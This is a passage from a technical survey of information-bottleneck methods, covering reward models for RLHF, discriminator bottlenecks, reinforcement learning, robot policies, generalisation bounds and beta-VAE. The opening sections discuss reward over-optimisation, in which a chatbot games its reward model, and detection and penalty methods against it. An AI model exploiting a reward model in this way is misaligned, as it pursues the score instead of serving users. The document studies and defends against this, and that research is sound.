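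Their "cluster separation index" quantifies this. It groups the new answers' codes into clusters and adds up the distances from each cluster's centre to the nearest original answer, weighted by the number of answers in the cluster. In training against a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when the outliers appeared. One proposed rule stops training when the index changes by more than ten times its average earlier change. Computing the codes requires an InfoRM model, but the chatbot can be training against any reward model.

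### The 2025 follow-up

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a code lies from the average code of the original answers, relative to the usual spread in each direction. If the original codes have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 along two uncorrelated coordinates, a shift of 0.5 counts as 0.5 along the first and 5 along the second. They call an answer an outlier if less than 1% of a Gaussian fitted to the original codes lies farther out by this measure, and they track the share of outliers during training.

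They also subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward to discourage the chatbot from producing outliers. Unlike the drift penalty, this penalty lets the chatbot change its wording freely as long as the code stays in a familiar region. The share of outliers stayed low in these runs, but this is weak evidence of success because training directly penalized the distance that defines an outlier, so GPT-4's comparisons are a better test.

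On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM without the distance term beat a standard reward model with a drift penalty in 62% to 71% of comparisons across four language models, and lost in 9% to 15%. The results on harmlessness prompts were much closer.

| Language model | InfoRM | InfoRM with distance term |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9 / 28.4 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6 / 32.9 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.1 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 18.8 |
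| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.7 / 37.8 | 33.9 / 27.1 |

Without the distance term, InfoRM loses on two of the four models. The first paper's lead of 44.3 to 11.4 on these prompts seems to have depended on the training mix. The follow-up reports almost identical figures for training with two helpfulness prompts per harmlessness prompt, which it describes as a low-risk setting. The table comes from training with equal numbers of each, where over-optimisation is more likely. The bottleneck reduced over-optimisation there, but a further limit on the chatbot was still necessary. When Miao and colleagues gave InfoRM an ordinary drift penalty, the version with the distance term beat it by only four to six points on harmlessness prompts, but by much more on helpfulness prompts.

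The follow-up also measured how often the reward models scored the better answer higher. On data like the training data, InfoRM was on average only 0.3 points more accurate than the standard model, and with Mistral and Qwen2.5 it was slightly less accurate. On four benchmarks from other sources, it was more accurate in all 16 comparisons, by an average of two points. We would expect this pattern if the penalty removed cues that work only on the training distribution, and the comparison doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgments.

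*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), which proposes a competing method, provides the clearest outside comparison. It trained reward models on a different set of preferences and measured how closely their scores followed answer length. Its own method had a correlation of 0.468, the lowest of the methods tested, which included InfoRM. So InfoRM did not remove length bias as completely as a method aimed at that bias, although the researchers had an obvious interest in their own method doing better. Ng and colleagues instead model the relevant and irrelevant factors as separate hidden variables and use only the relevant ones to train the reward model, which avoids relying on compression to tell them apart.

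### Limiting what a discriminator sees

Generative adversarial training, which is unrelated to the defence against adversarial examples, trains two networks against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator improves by following the discriminator's gradient. In adversarial imitation, a simulated character replaces the generator, and the discriminator compares its movements with a recording of a person. The discriminator's output is used as the reward, so the discriminator serves as a reward model.

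Adversarial training breaks down when the discriminator gets too good. If some detail separates every fake from every real example, the discriminator can be certain about all of them. Its output is then almost flat around the fakes, so the generator gets no indication of how to change them. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, prevent this by making the discriminator classify a noisy code and keeping the average KL term within a fixed limit, I_c.

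For imitation, they set I_c to 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits. Telling real from fake without error takes 1 bit when both are equally common, so a discriminator limited to 0.72 bits must misclassify at least about one noisy code in 20. The real and fake codes therefore have to overlap, and the discriminator's output changes gradually between them.

No single β would keep the KL term at the budget, because the generator keeps changing. Peng and colleagues therefore adjust β after every training step:

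β ← max(0, β + α × (average KL − I_c)).

When the KL term is above the budget, β rises and strengthens the penalty; when it is below, β falls, but never below zero. With their α of 0.00001, a KL term of 20.5 nats raises β by 0.0002 per step, while a KL term of 0.3 nats lowers it by 0.000002. The user therefore chooses how much information to allow instead of how strongly to penalize it. In their test on imitating a video of running, the adaptive β did best. A small fixed β gave no benefit, and a large one sped up early learning but led to a worse final result.

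In the main experiment, a simulated human figure learned each skill from one motion-capture clip. The table gives the average error in the figure's joint angles, in radians. The hand-written reward needs no discriminator.

| Skill | No bottleneck | Noise added to input | Noise added to code | Bottleneck | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
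| Cartwheel | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Dance | 1.31 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Run | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Spinning kick | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The two noise columns make this one of the better tests of whether the penalty matters. On the cartwheel, dance and kick, the bottleneck cuts the error to about half that of the better noise-only version, or less. On the backflip and run, the difference is within the variation between the three training runs. Peng and colleagues explain that without a penalty, the network can learn a code in which the noise hardly matters, for instance by spreading its values far apart, which the KL term penalizes.

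The results of their maze experiment are less clear. The discriminator learned a reward from an expert's route, and a new agent then used that reward in a mirror image of the maze. In an S-shaped maze, the average return was −0.2 without a bottleneck, 62.3 with a noisy code and β at zero, and 74.0 with the penalty. Most of the gain therefore came from the noisy code, and the further gain from the penalty is small compared with the standard deviation of over 30 between runs. In a simpler C-shaped maze, the noisy code alone lowered the return from −15.3 to −25.5, and the penalty raised it to −10.0. Adding a separate penalty on the discriminator's gradient raised the return in the S-shaped maze to 156.5, about the same as the expert's.

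The method also stabilised image generation on CIFAR-10, where networks with no bottleneck, or with noise alone, were prone to diverge. But training often diverged when the method was combined with spectral normalisation, another stabiliser, which limits how sharply each layer's output can change with its input.

### Where to put the noise in reinforcement learning

A program that learns a video game from a few hundred levels may memorise their appearance and fail on new ones. Penalising the information it keeps about the screen could help, but the noise that comes with the penalty can also affect which training data it collects. The program collects data by playing, so noise can make it walk off a ledge and never reach the rest of the level. Classifiers don't have this problem because their training images stay the same however noisy the code is.

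Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, identified two further problems. The agent learns with the help of a "critic", a network that predicts future reward, and noise makes those predictions less reliable. The training rule also uses the ratio of an action's current probability to its probability when the agent took it. Separate noise in the two probabilities makes this ratio fluctuate.

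Their solution is to use the mean of the code, without noise, when the agent plays and when the critic makes predictions. Noise enters only the update to the policy, the part of the network that chooses actions, and only in part:

update = λ × (gradient without noise) + (1 − λ) × (gradient with noise).

At λ = 1 there is no noise, and the KL term in effect penalizes the squared size of the code's mean. Comparing this with λ = 0.5 shows what noise adds to the penalty. On CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent trained on 500 levels and then faced new ones, λ = 0.5 did better, so noise in the right place helped when combined with the penalty. Dropout, which adds noise but no information penalty, lowered the score below that of an agent with only weight decay and altered training images. The CoinRun results come from only three runs per method.

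The gains were larger in a grid world where the agent had to cross one to three rooms, with a new layout each time. With the bottleneck and selective noise, the agent reached the goal in 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts. Agents without a bottleneck solved under 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones. In one-room layouts, selective noise slightly reduced performance, perhaps because a little randomness helps an agent explore.

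*Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used a similar penalty, with annealing, to help agents handle changes in physics instead of appearance. An agent trained to balance a pole on a cart could cope with physical parameters more than ten times larger than those in training.

### Robot manipulation

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Information Filtering via Variational Regularization for Robot Manipulation*, put the bottleneck in an unusual place, the policy's decoder. They started from DP3, a robot policy that learns from demonstrations. Its encoder compresses a 3D view of the scene to 64 or 128 numbers, and a decoder with about 250 million parameters then turns random noise, step by step, into a sequence of movements. Because the scene code was so small, they suspected that the excess information was in the decoder.

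A simple test supported this. They randomly switched off some of the intermediate features in the trained decoder, without retraining it, and the robot's success rate went up on several tasks. In a version with a transformer decoder, skipping one of the middle layers also helped. They therefore put a noisy code at that point in the decoder. The code's mean and standard deviation depend on the intermediate features and on the "context", which includes the encoded scene. The training loss is the squared error in the predicted movements plus β times the KL term.

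| Benchmark | Decoder | DP3 | With the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin2.0 (two-armed robots) | U-Net | 56.6% | 63.8% |
| RoboTwin2.0 | Transformer | 62.7% | 67.0% |
| Adroit (robot hand) | U-Net | 68.6% | 73.7% |
| Adroit | Transformer | 70.4% | 73.8% |
| MetaWorld (one-armed robots) | U-Net | 63.1% | 68.1% |
| MetaWorld | Transformer | 64.6% | 67.7% |

The gains of three to seven points are consistent across benchmarks and decoders, and RoboTwin2.0 covers 27 tasks with 100 scenes each. A real robot stacked cups in 13 of 15 attempts with the module and 11 of 15 without it, a difference too small to add much evidence.

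The module adds more than an information penalty, though, and Zhang and colleagues' comparisons on four tasks suggest that the other parts matter more.

| Version, with a U-Net decoder | Average success |
|---|---|
| DP3 | 63.8% |
| Narrower decoder | 55.8% |
| Plain information bottleneck | 63.1% |
| The module without context | 66.4% |
| Dropout | 67.2% |
| The full module | 71.6% |

A plain bottleneck did slightly worse than no bottleneck, and dropout did slightly better than the module without context. Five of the eight points gained came from giving the module the context, which adds information to the decoder rather than removing it. The penalty is also extremely weak, with β at 10⁻⁹. Even if each of the decoder's 8,192 intermediate features had a KL term of 3.8 nats, together they would add only 0.00003 to the loss. Most of the improvement here probably comes from supplying the scene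 information a second time, deep inside the decoder. In Peng and colleagues' imitation experiments, by contrast, noise without the penalty clearly fell short on the harder skills.

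## Why would limiting information make a classifier generalise?

The generalisation gap is the difference between a classifier's average loss on new examples and on the training examples. A regulariser improves results on new data if it narrows this gap by more than it raises the training loss. VIB and CEB sometimes do so, but in several comparisons, extra layers, noise or a pull towards class averages could account for much of the gain. Some researchers attribute the gain to the geometry of noisy codes and some to the removal of irrelevant detail, while others have proved theorems that bound the gap in terms of the amount of information in the code.

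### Noise and margins

Suppose the encoder outputs a point and training adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the points for two equally common classes are a distance d apart, even the best decoder confuses the classes 16% of the time at d = 2, 2.3% at d = 4 and 0.13% at d = 6. Minimising cross-entropy therefore pushes the classes several standard deviations apart.

VIB penalises this distance. With σ fixed at 1, a coordinate with mean μ has a KL term of ½μ² nats, so placing the two classes at −3 and 3 gives a KL term of 4.5 nats per image. To memorise 128 training images by giving them separate codes at least 6 apart, a network could set seven coordinates to −3 or 3, which raises the KL term to 31.5 nats per image. The extra 27 nats don't reduce cross-entropy once the classes are separate, so the code with the lower loss puts all images of a class in the same place.

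During training, noise turns each image's code into a cloud of points, and the decoder has to classify nearly the whole cloud correctly. The boundary between the classes therefore ends up some distance, called the margin, from the centre of every cloud. A new image gets the right label if its code falls within the margin of a training image of its class, but training with noise does not guarantee that it will. Although the noise makes the decoder tolerate small changes in the code, it is added after the encoder, which can still map a new image to the wrong side of the boundary.

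Noise also has little effect without a penalty, because the encoder can make it negligible by shrinking σ or spreading its codes far apart. In Alemi and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, noise alone barely raised accuracy.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, derive a similar geometry without any information penalty. They show that minimising the average cross-entropy of a network with slightly noisy activations also maximises I(Z;Y). The best code then stretches the space near the boundary between two classes and contracts it elsewhere, which reduces the effect of noise where a small error could change the class. Their networks trained on MNIST showed this pattern. Cross-entropy and noise thus already favour contraction within a class, and a penalty may only strengthen it. But the theory describes a network that has adapted to the whole data distribution,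 so it doesn't address the gap between a finite training set and new data.

### How close is this to ordinary regularisation?

The simple form of CEB that Fischer and Alemi use adds noise to each code and pulls the code towards its class mean. Both parts resemble older regularisers.

The noise acts as a penalty on the decoder's weights. Take a linear decoder with one weight vector per class, two classes, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Expanding the loss to second order in the noise shows that the noise adds approximately

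½ p(1 − p)‖w₁ − w₀‖²,

where p is the predicted probability of one class. If the weight vectors differ by 2, this adds 0.18 to the loss at p = 0.9 and 0.02 at p = 0.99. Ordinary weight decay penalises large weights regardless of the example, whereas noise penalises them mostly through examples that the classifier is unsure about. Dropout has a similar effect.

The pull towards the class mean is nearly identical to centre loss, which matched VIB's accuracy on CIFAR-100. CEB is even closer to centre loss than VIB is. VIB pulls every code towards zero, which limits how far apart the classes can be, whereas CEB lets the network move the class means apart without increasing the penalty. Once they are so far apart that the noise hardly affects classification, the remaining effect of CEB is mostly that of centre loss.

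Fischer and Alemi report that the best ρ is usually a little above 0 for networks of modest size and approaches 0 as capacity grows. Larger networks therefore do best with a stronger pull. This result is what one would expect of a regulariser, but it fits the information account equally well, since Wu and colleagues' theory predicts that larger networks can still learn under stronger compression.

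Some evidence suggests that the arrangement of the codes matters more than the number of bits. *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski, 2024) cites experiments by Geiger and Koch in which the generalisation gap depended on "geometric compression" and not on I(X;Z). Geometric compression means that the codes gather around a small number of points, which centre loss encourages directly.

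### Insensitivity to irrelevant detail

Achille and Soatto (2017) formalised the idea that compression removes nuisance factors in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) states the result that a sufficient representation is as insensitive to nuisances as possible exactly when it is minimal.

A nuisance, N, is anything that affects the input but is independent of the label. The argument has four steps.

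1. The code depends on the label and the nuisance only through the input, so I(X;Z) is at least I(Z;Y,N), the information that Z holds about the two together.
2. That information splits into two parts: I(Z;Y,N) = I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N).
3. Because N and Y are independent, knowing N cannot reduce the information that Z gives about Y, so I(Z;Y|N) is at least I(Z;Y).
4. Z is sufficient, so I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y).

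Together, these give

I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y).

The right-hand side is the surplus information that CEB penalises. A minimal code makes this surplus as small as possible, which limits how much information the code can contain about any nuisance.

To prove the converse, we construct a nuisance that accounts for everything in the input that the label does not determine. If the label is an exact function of the input, the two sides are equal, so a code with surplus information must be sensitive to that nuisance. If the labels are noisy, the two sides can differ slightly.

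In the earlier parity example, whether X is above 2 is a nuisance because it is independent of parity. A code that keeps all of X has 1 bit of surplus, which is the information about whether X is above 2.

In Achille and Soatto's controlled experiment with digits pasted over photographs, compression made the irrelevant digit harder to identify, which supports the prediction. In a deep network, a later layer cannot hold more information about the input than an earlier one, so if the last layer is sufficient, it is at least as insensitive to nuisances as all the layers before it. It is not necessarily more insensitive, because an invertible layer discards nothing.

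The theorem assumes that the nuisance is independent of the label. Cows usually stand on grass, so grass carries information about the label "cow", and a sufficient code may have to keep that information. A reward model that favours long answers has the same problem.

A more basic difficulty is that the theorem concerns the true distribution, while a network is trained on only a sample. In a small training set, some irrelevant features will match the labels by chance. A code built on such a feature can be sufficient and minimal on the training set, yet useless on new images. The theorem therefore describes what an ideal code leaves out, but does not show that a network trained on limited data will find that code.

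### Bounds that use mutual information

Linking compression to performance on new data requires a bound on the generalisation gap that depends on the number of training examples, n. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010) took an early step by using the mutual information between code and input to bound the error in estimating I(Z;Y) from a finite sample, for discrete codes.

The best-known bound of this kind grows exponentially with that information. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, attribute it to a 2019 conjecture by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues:

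gap ≤ √[(2^I(X;Z) + log(2/δ))/(2n)].

Information is measured in bits, and the bound should hold with probability at least 1 − δ. A code with I bits of information behaves roughly like one with 2^I codewords, and the network has to learn a label for each. With 60,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.01 for a code with 3.3 bits, 0.09 for 10 bits and 0.74 for 16 bits. Once the code has more than a few bits, every two extra bits double the bound, so compression would matter a great deal.

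If the encoder is fixed before anyone draws the training data, Kawaguchi and colleagues prove a much better bound. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

gap ≲ √[(I(X;Z|Y) + 1)/n].

The information now enters the bound directly instead of as an exponent, and the bound counts only I(X;Z|Y), the information that the code Z carries about the input X beyond the label Y. In the proof, about 2^I(X;Z|Y) codes account for nearly all the probability within a class, and the error depends on the logarithm of that number. The bound can apply when the encoder was trained on another dataset and only the layers after it are trained on the new one.

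Neither formula works for an encoder trained on the same data, which is the usual case for VIB. In a simple version of a counterexample found by Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues, every image has a random label, 0 or 1, and the encoder stores the training set as a lookup table. It outputs the stored label for each training image and 0 for every other image, so its accuracy is 100% on the training images and 50% on new ones. Almost every possible image gets the code 0, so I(X;Z) over the whole distribution is close to zero. With 60,000 examples, the exponential formula would limit the gap between training and new-image accuracy to 0.6 percentage points, but the actual gap is 50.

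VIB computes its penalty on the training images, where the lookup code holds 1 bit. A code that generalises for two real classes also holds 1 bit, so the penalty doesn't favour it over the lookup code. Yet in Fischer's random-label experiment, strongly compressed networks failed to memorise the labels. The information in the final code can't explain this, because a code that memorises random labels needs no more bits than a code for real ones. Gradient descent may have difficulty finding a memorising code when noise and the penalty are present from the start.

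Kawaguchi and colleagues repair the bound by adding a term for the encoder, φ, and the training set, S:

gap ≲ √[(I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S) + 1)/n].

The new term, I(φ;S), measures how much the trained encoder depends on the particular examples it saw. It is huge for the lookup table and may also be huge for an ordinary network, but VIB does not penalise it. If the only known limit on I(φ;S) is the storage the weights take up, a million 32-bit weights allow it to be as large as 32 million bits. With 60,000 examples, that gives a bound of about 19 on a loss that never exceeds 1. The true value of I(φ;S) could be far smaller, but this would have to be shown.

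Kawaguchi and colleagues estimated these quantities and measured how strongly they correlated with the gap. They trained 216 small networks to classify points in a plane, holding the estimate of I(X;Z) roughly constant, and 540 image networks on CIFAR-10 with no information penalty. The table gives correlations with the gap in loss. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the first and third rows use the layer with the smallest value.

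| Measure | Small networks | CIFAR-10 networks |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z\|Y) | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Information between all the weights and the training set | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| I(X;Z\|Y) plus the encoder term | 0.41 | 0.85 |

The sum does best in both experiments, as the theorem suggests, though on the small networks the correlation is weak and the improvement is slight. On CIFAR-10, the result depends on how one combines the layers. Averaging I(X;Z|Y) over the layers instead of taking the smallest gives a correlation of only 0.21, but still ranks the networks almost as well as the sum does.

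These correlations come from networks that also differed in architecture, weight decay and batch size, and any of those differences could have changed both the information and the generalisation gap. In a further experiment with small networks, Kawaguchi and colleagues did impose an information penalty. Both measures of information in the code then became worse predictors of the gap.

### What the bounds leave out for noisy codes

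Sefidgaran and colleagues found entropy terms in the quantities that Kawaguchi and colleagues treat as constants. With these terms added back, the bound depends on H(Z|Y) + H(φ), the full entropy of the code within each class plus the full entropy of the encoder. Kawaguchi and colleagues acknowledge the term for noise in the code, but point out that it does not grow with n and is zero when the code is a fixed function of the input.

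But for VIB the noise term is large. Within a class, the entropy of the code is the information about the input plus the entropy of the noise:

H(Z|Y) = I(X;Z|Y) + H(Z|X,Y).

If more noise lowers the first part by 2 bits and raises the second by 2, the bound does not improve. Even an unused VIB coordinate, rounded to one decimal place, has about 5.4 bits of entropy, all of which count toward the bound. Sefidgaran and colleagues also suspect that another quantity treated as a constant can grow as 2^H(Z|Y), which would bring back the exponential dependence.

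Vera, Rey Vega and Piantanida (2021), in *The Role of Mutual Information in Variational Classifiers*, treat noisy encoders directly. The main term of their bound is

|true cross-entropy − training cross-entropy| ≤ constant × √I(X;Z) × log(n)/√n.

This result is the closest match to the VIB loss because it concerns cross-entropy and a random code. Its proof requires an encoder that changes continuously with the input and a family of networks that a finite number of its members can approximate. The result also includes a term for how far the decoder is from the best one for that encoder.

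The bound's weak point is a step that divides the input space into K cells for each class. Treating all images in a cell as one causes an error that, by Vera and colleagues' estimate, shrinks only as K^(−1/d) for inputs with d dimensions. The information term is also multiplied by a factor of at least K. For a 784-pixel image, halving the error would take 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) times as many cells and would increase that factor by at least as much. Real images may need far fewer cells if they occupy a small part of the space, but as it stands the bound cannot give a useful number for them. Vera and colleagues say they aimed to show the role of information, not to obtain the tightest bound.

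They therefore tested the prediction only qualitatively, on 5,000 training images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. As they raised the weight on the KL term, both the KL term and the generalisation gap fell, and the two curves had similar shapes, especially on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence that information controls the gap, because raising the weight on a regulariser would normally lower both. They saw the same pattern in a restricted Boltzmann machine regularised with weight decay and no information penalty, where the fall in information was a by-product of smaller weights.

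### Description length instead of mutual information

A simple rule and a complicated one can have the same mutual information between input and output. Sefidgaran and colleagues describe a classifier that labels a number between 0 and 1 by whether it exceeds a threshold. A few examples are enough to place the threshold well, yet the output can carry a full bit of information about the input however many examples there are. A rule that switched labels a million times over the same interval could also carry one bit, but it would be much harder to learn.

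Their own bound compares the codes of the n training examples with the codes of n new examples. It uses a reference distribution, Q, for all 2n codes together. Q must be symmetric, meaning that its probability stays the same if two examples with the same label swap codes. The description length, MDL, is the average KL divergence from the actual distribution of the 2n codes to Q. For K classes, the bound is

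average gap ≤ 2√[(2 MDL + K + 2)/n].

A symmetric Q treats training and new examples alike. If the codes fit Q closely, training and new examples in the same class have similar codes, so a decoder that works on the training examples will tend to work on the new ones. The bound holds for any decoder.

The lookup table fails this test, as it should. Among the examples labelled 1, training images have the code 1 and new images have the code 0. A symmetric Q has to spread its probability over every arrangement of those codes, which adds about 0.69 nats per example to the description length. The description length therefore grows in proportion to n, and the bound gives no guarantee however large n is.

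Sefidgaran and colleagues also give a version of the bound for codes without noise, whose exact description could take infinitely many bits. They add noise only when measuring the description length, and the bound grows by the resulting change in the gap. If codes cluster tightly around a few points, replacing each code with the nearest point adds little to the bound, which is how the theory explains geometric compression.

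Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025) improved the rate in *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors*. When the training error is zero, the new bound shrinks roughly as MDL/n instead of its square root. If MDL/n is 0.01, the bound is roughly 0.01 instead of 0.1, before constants. Their comparison of the two bounds over a range of MDL/n values shows which bound is tighter, but not what MDL/n a trained network reaches.

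They also turned the theory into a penalty. Each class has its own prior, a mixture of several Gaussians, and training updates the mixtures along with the network. For each batch, the method calculates how well every Gaussian in a class's mixture fits each code of that class, then moves the Gaussians a small step towards the codes they fit best. It also adds a little noise to the Gaussians so that they don't follow the training set too closely. The table gives test accuracy for small image networks, averaged over five runs. INTEL is a set of photographs, and USPS is a set of handwritten digits. The "one Gaussian at a time" column shows results for their earlier method, which gives each code one prior from a small set for its class.

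| Network and data | No penalty | VIB | One Gaussian at a time | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 61.2% | 62.6% | 64.9% | 68.1% |
| Four-layer network, USPS | 94.8% | 95.2% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| Four-layer network, INTEL | 75.6% | 75.9% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 82.9% | 83.5% | 84.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 45.4% | 45.8% | 46.3% | 49.7% |

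The mixture has the highest accuracy in every comparison, beating the next best method by 0.8 to 3.4 points, while VIB gains at most 1.4 points over no penalty. Each figure is the best test accuracy over the values of β, which gives the penalised methods an advantage over the unpenalised network. The table leaves out CEB and centre loss, which are the most obvious methods to compare against because both already give each class its own reference.

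The bound probably does not explain these gains. New examples are not available during training, so the penalty uses only the half of the description length that comes from training codes and omits the half that exposes the lookup table. On training images alone, the lookup table gives every image in a class the same code, and a learned prior for that class can fit it closely. The slow, noisy updates are meant to make up for some of this, but the bound does not cover the penalty as implemented. The network minimises an objective close to CEB with a more flexible reference for each class, so the geometric explanation fits these results at least as well.

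### Does ordinary training compress?

Much of the interest in using information to explain generalisation came from a claim about networks trained without an information penalty. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that in ordinary training the network first fits the labels, and then I(X;Z) falls while I(Z;Y) stays high. They argued that this second phase, compression, is why deep networks generalise.

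Saxe and colleagues (2018) traced the effect mainly to the activation function. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1, and estimated information by sorting the outputs into bins. As the weights grow, more outputs end up in the outermost bins, and the estimate falls. Networks with ReLU units, whose outputs do not level off for positive inputs, generally showed no such phase but could still generalise. Saxe and colleagues also found networks that compressed but generalised badly.

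I(X;Z) is also hard to measure. Amjad and Geiger showed that it is infinite for many common networks when the input is continuous and the network adds no noise. On a finite training set, it usually stays at its maximum throughout training because the network gives every image a different code. To see any change, researchers have to add noise or group values into bins, and the result depends on the width they choose. For example, outputs of 0.12 and 0.14 share a bin when the width is 0.1 but not when it is 0.01. Kawaguchi and colleagues account for this by adding an error term to their bound, so wider bins lower the information but raise the error.

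These objections have limited force against VIB. Its noise is part of the network, so I(X;Z) is finite and changes smoothly with the weights, and the KL term gives an upper bound without any binning. VIB also imposes compression directly, so it doesn't matter whether ordinary training compresses by itself. Saxe and colleagues showed that compression isn't necessary for good generalisation, which leaves open whether imposing it helps. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling information as one way, but not the only way, to control the generalisation gap. Vera and colleagues accept that the evidence does not support the two-phase theory, but still think an explicit penalty could improve performance.

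*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses the older account, in which generalisation comes from memorisation followed by compression, to motivate an explicit penalty. It adds the penalty to enforce that pattern in networks that predict human-readable concepts before the final label. The penalty may work, but the disputed claim that ordinary training follows this pattern does not support using it.

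Noise also partly addresses the complaint that mutual information ignores how codes are arranged. Suppose eight images are encoded as points on a line, with four of one class on the left and four of the other on the right. Without noise, I(X;Z) is 3 bits. It is still 3 bits if the two classes alternate along the line, although the decoder then needs seven boundaries instead of one. With enough noise to blur neighbouring points, only the two middle images in the sorted arrangement are easily mistaken for the other class, whereas every image is in the alternating one. I(Z;Y) is therefore higher for the sorted code, so a noisy objective favours simple boundaries.

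Other objections apply fully to VIB. A network can compress and still memorise, as the lookup table shows. The noise that makes the information finite is also often absent after training, as in Fischer and Alemi's networks, so a bound for the noisy classifier doesn't automatically cover the noiseless one that people use. A decoder trained on noisy codes should behave similarly at the centre of each code's distribution, but that argument again depends on margins.

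### From the code to the weights

Recent theory has moved further away from relying on I(X;Z) alone. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reformulates the bottleneck in terms of synergy, the information that features provide only in combination, and gives arguments and experiments that link synergy to better generalisation.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, return to the problem of a learned encoder. They consider the information between all m training inputs and their codes, and show that it is at most

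I(inputs; codes | φ) + I(inputs; φ).

The first term is the usual bottleneck quantity for a given encoder. The second depends on how much the encoder varies with the training inputs, and is at most the average number of bits needed to write down the network's weights. Compressing the weights therefore limits the second term, which VIB does not penalise.

Measuring the description length of the weights by their usual storage format gives a uselessly large number, so Yang and colleagues estimate it from the course of training. They split the training set into blocks, measure the loss on each block's labels using a network trained only on the earlier blocks, and add up these losses. Subtracting the final network's loss on the whole training set gives the "prequential regret", which is their estimate. Suppose there are three blocks of 1,000 images in ten classes. An untrained network has a loss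 of 2.3 nats per label on the first block, a network trained on that block has 1.5 on the second, and a network trained on both has 1.0 on the third, for a total of 4,800 nats. If the final network's loss is 0.05 nats per label, or 150 nats over the whole set, the regret is 4,650 nats.

Yang and colleagues prove that when the final network fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper limit on the description length of the weights, under the distribution of weights that the training method produces. They use this result to bound the generalisation gap. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlations between the regret and the gap were above 0.9, higher than Kawaguchi and colleagues' 0.85, though the two studies used different networks.

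The high correlation is partly to be expected, because every block is new to the network when its loss is measured. The regret therefore largely measures how well partly trained networks did on unseen examples. It is practical because it needs no separate test set or estimate of mutual information. But one can calculate it for any classifier, with or without a bottleneck, so a low regret would not show that limiting I(X;Z) narrowed the gap.

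## How does β-VAE carry the penalty over to generative models, and what did it report?

β-VAE applies the information penalty without labels, to a network that only has to rebuild its input. Higgins and colleagues assume that images come from factors of variation, at least some of them independent, such as an object's position, size and colour. A short code for such images, they reasoned, should tend to rediscover those factors.

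### From a limit to a multiplier

They start from a constrained problem:

maximise E[log p(x|z)] subject to KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)) < ε.

The first expression is the reconstruction term of the ELBO, and ε is the cap. They chose a standard Gaussian prior both to limit the code's capacity and to encourage its coordinates to be independent. The usual way to solve such a problem is to subtract a multiple of the amount by which the KL term exceeds its cap:

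E[log p(x|z)] − β [KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)) − ε].

The product βε does not depend on the network's weights for a given β, so dropping it leaves the β-VAE objective:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)).

At β = 1, the β-VAE objective is the ELBO of an ordinary VAE. A larger β gives a looser lower bound on the evidence, because the KL term is never negative.

When the multiplier β is 4, an extra nat of KL improves the objective only if it raises the image's log-probability by more than 4 nats. In practice, users choose β rather than the cap ε. The cap that a given β corresponds to depends on the dataset and the architecture, so no single β suits every problem. Peng and colleagues instead fix the cap for their discriminator and let β adjust automatically.

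### The input as its own label

Putting the input x in place of the label y in the VIB loss gives

loss = E[−log q(x|z)] + β × average of KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)),

which is the β-VAE objective with its sign reversed. Alemi and colleagues derived this in an appendix and noted that the two methods read the same formula differently. In a VAE, the prior and decoder define the model, and the encoder is an approximation added for training. In VIB, the encoder defines the model, and the prior and decoder are the approximations. *IB-GAN* (2025) still describes the β-VAE objective as equivalent to the variational form of the bottleneck.

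The losses match, but *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that the exact objective behind them becomes trivial when Y is X. The objective I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) then reduces to (1 − β) I(X;Z), so the best code keeps all the information about X when β < 1 and none of it when β > 1. Yet β-VAE works at β = 4 with a code that is far from empty.

Alemi and colleagues framed the problem slightly differently, rewarding information about the image while penalising information about its index in the dataset. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) describes the aim as preserving a data point's location while forgetting its identity. But in a training set of distinct images, the image and its index determine each other, so the two terms still measure the same information.

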